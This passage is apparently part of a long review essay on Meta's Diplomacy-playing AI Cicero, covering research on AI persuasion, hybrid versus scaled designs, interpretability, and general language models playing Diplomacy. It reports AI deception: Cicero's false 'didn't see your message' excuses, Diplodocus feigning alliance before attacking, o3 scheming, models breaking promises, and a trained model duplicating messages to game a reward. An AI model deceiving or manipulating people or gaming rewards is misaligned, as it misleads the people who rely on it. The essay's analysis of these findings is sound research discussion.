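The AI systems gained their advantage by writing more. When the researchers limited a model to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. So Mowshowitz was right that machines can benefit from writing more than people, even if this was probably not why Cicero won. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

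In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Cicero's critics mostly feared manipulation. But a persuasive chatbot can mislead people without the scheming Diplomacy is known for if they can't tell true claims from false ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

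Covert persuasion, which is closer to what people feared from Cicero, has been much less effective than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They concluded that experiments with arranged conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments had carried over to the real world.

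Both teams tested general chatbots rather than descendants of Cicero, which supports LawrenceC's view of where the larger risk lay. The comparison with covert persuasion isn't exact, though, because Cicero's opponents knew that everyone in the game was trying to influence them, even if they didn't know that Cicero was a machine.

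## Marcus and Davis on what the hybrid design means for AI

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were more interested in how Meta had made Cicero work than in whether it was dangerous. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the idea that bigger neural networks are enough for AI, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. Their essay, *What Does Meta AI's Diplomacy-Winning Cicero Mean for AI?*, came out in Marcus's newsletter on 25 November 2022, and Communications of the ACM republished it.

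Marcus and Davis called Cicero's results "genuinely impressive" and wrote that no earlier AI system had combined language and action so deeply. Game theory had given Meta a way to choose moves, but it deals with actions, not language, and they were "frankly impressed" that the team had managed to combine the two.

Marcus and Davis were most struck by how much of Cicero had been designed by hand. AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, each have a fairly simple overall structure, but Meta's engineers divided Cicero into specialised modules before any training began. Marcus and Davis compared this to "Good Old Fashioned AI", the hand-programmed systems of earlier decades. They also said Cicero had far more "innateness", or built-in rather than learned structure, than recent systems.

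The training data was just as varied. Marcus and Davis counted four kinds:

- the records of human games from webDiplomacy.net
- a language model that had already learned from billions of words, which the team trained further on the players' messages
- thousands of expert judgements of messages from an early version of Cicero
- synthetic datasets aimed at particular faults, such as a set of deliberately invalid messages for training a filter, and others to stop Cicero miscounting units or misreading negation, along with games of self-play

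The first two, which make up most of the text, could appear in any deep learning project. The case for hand-crafting depends on the other two.

Marcus and Davis called some parts of Cicero neurosymbolic, meaning that those parts combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Their best example is the link between messages and the notation for moves. Cicero has to learn that a question about supporting an attack on Belgium corresponds to an order such as "NTH S BEL". (In Diplomacy, "NTH" stands for the North Sea, though Marcus and Davis took it to mean the Netherlands.) The planner passes its intent to the dialogue model in this notation, so the system depends on the symbols.

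Another of their examples, the treatment of lying, is weaker because only the decision to leave out suspicious turns was hand-built. A neural network picked out those turns, whereas Marcus and Davis thought the system searched later conversation for accusations of dishonesty.

Marcus and Davis concluded that Cicero was "hardly a poster child for simply making ever bigger models". They suggested that, if it was any guide, machine learning might prove more valuable inside highly structured systems than on its own. At a conference on the day of Meta's announcement, four senior researchers had argued against four younger ones that there was more to language processing than deep learning. Marcus and Davis thought Cicero supported the senior researchers' view.

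### One game on one map

Marcus and Davis were much more cautious about whether the design would work elsewhere. Human players could probably cope if the map showed Europe in 1400 or if forces could travel by air. Cicero has no simple way to take in a new map or rule, and it learned its language from messages about the standard board, so Marcus and Davis guessed that Meta would have to retrain it almost from scratch.

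AlphaZero could adapt to a similar change, such as a 20×20 Go board, just by practising against itself, whereas Cicero's developers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games.

This is a good objection to Cicero, but it is in tension with the essay's conclusion. AlphaZero adapts more easily because its designers built less into it. If hand-built structure ties a program to one game, Cicero's success is weak evidence that such structure leads to more general AI. Marcus and Davis partly accepted this. They thought the style of work might help with bidding in bridge or planning a wedding, but that little of Cicero's specific architecture would carry over.

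Cicero's dependence on human games comes partly from Diplomacy itself, because self-play doesn't teach a program what human allies expect. A single large network would also have had to learn this from human data.

Near the start of the essay, Marcus and Davis asked whether Meta had built an AI that could manipulate people in pursuit of world domination, as a friend of theirs had posted "perhaps half-seriously", and whether the deception involved created a new risk. They answered neither question directly. Their doubts about transfer imply that Cicero itself wasn't such a threat, since a program that can't handle a new map won't manipulate anyone outside the game. But the essay doesn't discuss what someone might build next, which worried Gwern and others more.

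### The scaling reply

On LessWrong, Gwern had already said that Cicero should not surprise anyone who believed the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI progress comes mainly from more computing power, data and model size. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the thread. He wrote that Meta's engineers had assembled several specialised networks by hand rather than adding more layers to one, which fitted Marcus's view at least as well as the scaling hypothesis.

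Gwern replied that he, unlike Marcus, had predicted the result while writing an essay on scaling. He added that the language model would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier. Meta had used 128 to 256 graphics processors to fine-tune its models, and Cicero needed eight graphics processors and 80 processor cores just to play. He thought Cicero would count as a victory for neurosymbolic methods only if Meta could have built it with the technology of about 2015.

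That test is too strict, because Marcus and Davis said only that large neural networks would be more valuable inside a structured system, not that symbols could replace them.

Gwern doubted that the modules mattered much, because the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. That figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's supplement, which reports that the nonsense classifiers alone rejected more than half of the dialogue model's messages. But the higher figure gives Marcus and Davis's argument little support. The classifiers are neural networks too, and they rejected so many messages because the dialogue model was small. Noam Brown, who has since moved to OpenAI, said in a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that the team had been "really bottlenecked on the quality of the language models" and learned during the project how much a larger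 one would have helped.

Gwern could instead have cited Meta's simulations, where Cicero did slightly better without its filters or the link between messages and plans. However, its opponents in those simulations mostly ignored the content of messages.

His most general complaint was that no result could count against the hybrid view. However well a large network does, someone can improve it by adding hand-built parts and then credit the combination. He expected larger and often simpler systems to overtake each hybrid within a few years. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he held that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

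Holtman said that both theories had this fault, since each could explain Cicero after the fact. He offered a counterexample to Sutton in generative adversarial networks, image generators in which one network makes pictures and another tries to spot the fakes. He saw them as a triumph of cleverly combining two components. Gwern, who had followed that research closely, answered that people had probably invented the idea several times before and got little from it until they had enough computing power. He added that when researchers compared the competing designs under equal conditions, the best scores hardly differed. Holtman replied that such comparisons can't measure how much ingenuity went into keeping progress going.

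He also made the more practical argument that scaling assumes a nearly endless supply of clean training data, which exists for games that a program can learn by playing itself but not for many real problems. Where data is scarce or misleading, designers have to build in some knowledge. Cicero fits this argument quite well, because its human data was full of lies and the team had to decide how to handle them.

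In his post on Cicero, Mowshowitz leaned towards Marcus because how Meta had built the program seemed more important to him than who had predicted its date. He also suspected that earlier Diplomacy programs had done badly because their developers weren't trying very hard and didn't want to use a lot of kludges.

LawrenceC agreed that Cicero was a complicated specialist, but he didn't think this should change anyone's mind, since much academic work in robotics already combines several techniques in a machine for one task. He expected someone to match Cicero in the next year or two with a more general model, without "all these dongles".

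### Who had predicted what

In June 2020, when programs still could not beat people even at no-press Diplomacy, Gwern wrote that agents using natural language "surely can't be too much more difficult", given the progress in language models. Brown had guessed the work would take a decade, but Meta needed three years. In his 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025.

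Gwern's prediction came closest, but its success is weaker evidence for scaling than he suggested. The sentence he quoted doesn't specify a date or a design. He also thought the problem could easily have gone unsolved until 2030 if Meta had not kept funding the work. If the date depended mostly on whether anyone chose to work on the problem, it isn't strong evidence for any particular theory of AI.

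Bigger language models also can't fully explain why Brown's forecast was off by seven years. Cicero's language model had less than twice as many parameters as the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better planning algorithms and a lot of engineering must account for some of the difference.

Kokotajlo's predicted date looks too late, although he was predicting play at the level of human experts, and Meta tested Cicero only in blitz games against players of mixed ability. His prediction about the method was less accurate. He imagined developers building a giant general model into a larger system and training the whole system by trial and error, whereas Meta combined small models, each with its own job.

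### Parts that people can inspect

Holtman claimed that hybrid systems are safer, which Marcus and Davis did not. He argued that engineers can usually test and understand a system built from separate components, with readable connections between them, better than one large network. For a high-risk use, he would choose such a system even if a single network did as well or better on the usual tests.

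Cicero's intents are a good example of a readable connection between its planning and its messages. A developer who wants to know why Cicero sent a message can look up the moves it was planning, or swap in a different plan and see whether the message changes.

Gwern thought this advantage would not last. He expected larger networks to have components that are easier to interpret, to rely less on brittle shortcuts, and to cope better with unusual cases. Work on making a hybrid safe might become useless once a bigger system replaced it. He also argued that a system simple enough to read like a set of rules may be too simple to solve real problems, and that a system not capable enough to understand its situation can be more dangerous than one that is.

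*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one that shows how much inspecting Cicero can reveal. It comes from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who was involved in Cicero's development. He said that when Cicero planned something another player would dislike, it drafted honest messages about the plan, but the filter for messages that would hurt its strategy rejected them all, so the player heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero would quite often open with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave it and kept cooperating.

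That excuse was false, and nobody had designed Cicero to make it. Zijlstra presumed that Cicero had learned it from people, who often say this after a silence. The message's intent would not have revealed the lie, because intents contain only the current turn's moves.

His account doesn't quite match the supplement, where this filter drops only three of eight drafts, so other filters may have removed the rest. Still, he could trace the behaviour to a particular part of the system, which would be much harder with a single network. Having separate parts helped the developers explain the deception afterwards but didn't prevent it.

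This kind of behaviour didn't require language. Zijlstra also described a no-press game, in which players send no messages and every order is visible on the board. He played Austria against Diplodocus, Meta's related program, as Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, as if to offer an alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it "immediately launched a crippling attack".

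Some evidence about interpreting large models that play Diplomacy now supports Gwern's side of the argument. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one such model and ran its game records through a second model, using a tool that picks out recurring features in text. They grouped the features into hypotheses about how play changed during training. When they gave these hypotheses to other language models as hints, 26 of 29 helped the models distinguish play from early in training from play late in training.

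The researchers had given the player a small reward for each message, so it sent duplicates, which the method detected. The player had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. But when 32 people tried to use 18 of the hypotheses, including some from other methods, the results varied widely, and several hypotheses made people less accurate. The researchers analysed what the model wrote, not its internal workings, so this is only an indirect test of Gwern's prediction. For now, using the method takes much more work than reading one of Cicero's intents.

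Brown remembers safety researchers agreeing with Holtman. He told Latent Space that after the release "a lot of the AI safety community was really happy" with Cicero, because its planned actions made it controllable. He said many researchers had contacted him to suggest that this might be a good way to make AI systems safe.

Little of the enthusiasm Brown remembers appeared in the public discussion on LessWrong. Holtman came closest to what Brown describes, and even he called Cicero a regulatory wake-up call. Most of the others were alarmed, critical of Meta or unimpressed. Brown's account may still be true, since people who write privately to a researcher are more likely to be admirers than people who comment on a forum, but nobody else can check how many wrote to him.

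### General models at the Diplomacy board

LawrenceC had forecast that general models would match Cicero by about the end of 2024. In the 2025 interview, Brown said he had not tested OpenAI's reasoning models on Diplomacy but that, as he understood it, current models did not play it very well. He wanted to see the leading models play each other.

In an article for Every, Alex Duffy launched AI Diplomacy, in which language models negotiate with and fight each other. He reported that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over winning.

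In August 2025, Duffy, Paech and colleagues took a systematic approach in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, writing software that lets a general model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The software turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and identifies the enemies and supply centres closest to each unit. The models also keep a private diary. In principle, the same method could describe a map of Europe in 1400 without retraining, although that does not mean the models would play well on it.

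Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. The games ended by the in-game year 1925 at the latest. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. o3 came first with 41.2, and the smallest model listed, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. The game engine rejected about 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to find promises and check them against the next orders. Four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. Cicero's 0.8% is not comparable, because it was a share of all messages and came from a different detector. Some of these models may have broken promises by mistake rather than to deceive. They broke promises of support most often, and general models tend to get support orders wrong.

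Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *DipLLM* that a language model they trained beat Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, so it doesn't have to consider every combination at once. But the games were no-press, meaning players couldn't send messages, so the result doesn't show that a language model can replace Cicero's way of negotiating.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) did compare language models with people, but only in how they negotiate. The researchers took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games, had three models write replies, and checked the replies for eight tactics, such as apologising, giving reasons and building rapport. The models' mix of tactics differed substantially from people's, and the models did especially badly at reassurance and sharing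 personal thoughts. Training on 18,420 conversation turns from players who were gaining ground brought the models closer to people, but the researchers did not test whether it helped the models win.

Yan and colleagues used a training method close to what Kokotajlo had imagined. They took Qwen3-235B, a general model with 235 billion parameters, and rewarded it mainly for gaining supply centres. The training cost about $30,000. One training run kept improving and the other levelled off, apparently because the model in that run never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. They reported no games against Cicero or people.

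LawrenceC's deadline passed without a published match, and none of these studies tested a general model against Cicero or human players in full-press Diplomacy. His forecast is therefore unconfirmed, but not refuted. Newer models have surpassed all those in the studies, so weak play in 2025 is a poor guide to what a general model could do at the end of 2026.

Brown now leans towards Gwern's view. He used to think a program had to model other agents explicitly, as Cicero's planner does when it predicts each player's moves. He told Latent Space that models seem to develop this understanding implicitly as they grow, including a sense that other agents have motives. He called the software people build around models "a crutch" and expected scale to make it unnecessary. But he didn't think making models bigger would be enough. He said that without reasoning models, which work through a problem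 before answering, scaling would have become prohibitively expensive before anyone reached superintelligence.

General-purpose models playing Diplomacy still rely on that crutch. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions for Devstral-Small to demand aggressive play, its wins rose from three games in ten to nine. Kimi-K2, a large Chinese model, may have shown some of the implicit understanding Brown described. It played aggressively against weak opponents but was much more restrained against strong ones. It may have recognised how strong its opponents were, or it may just have had fewer chances to attack.
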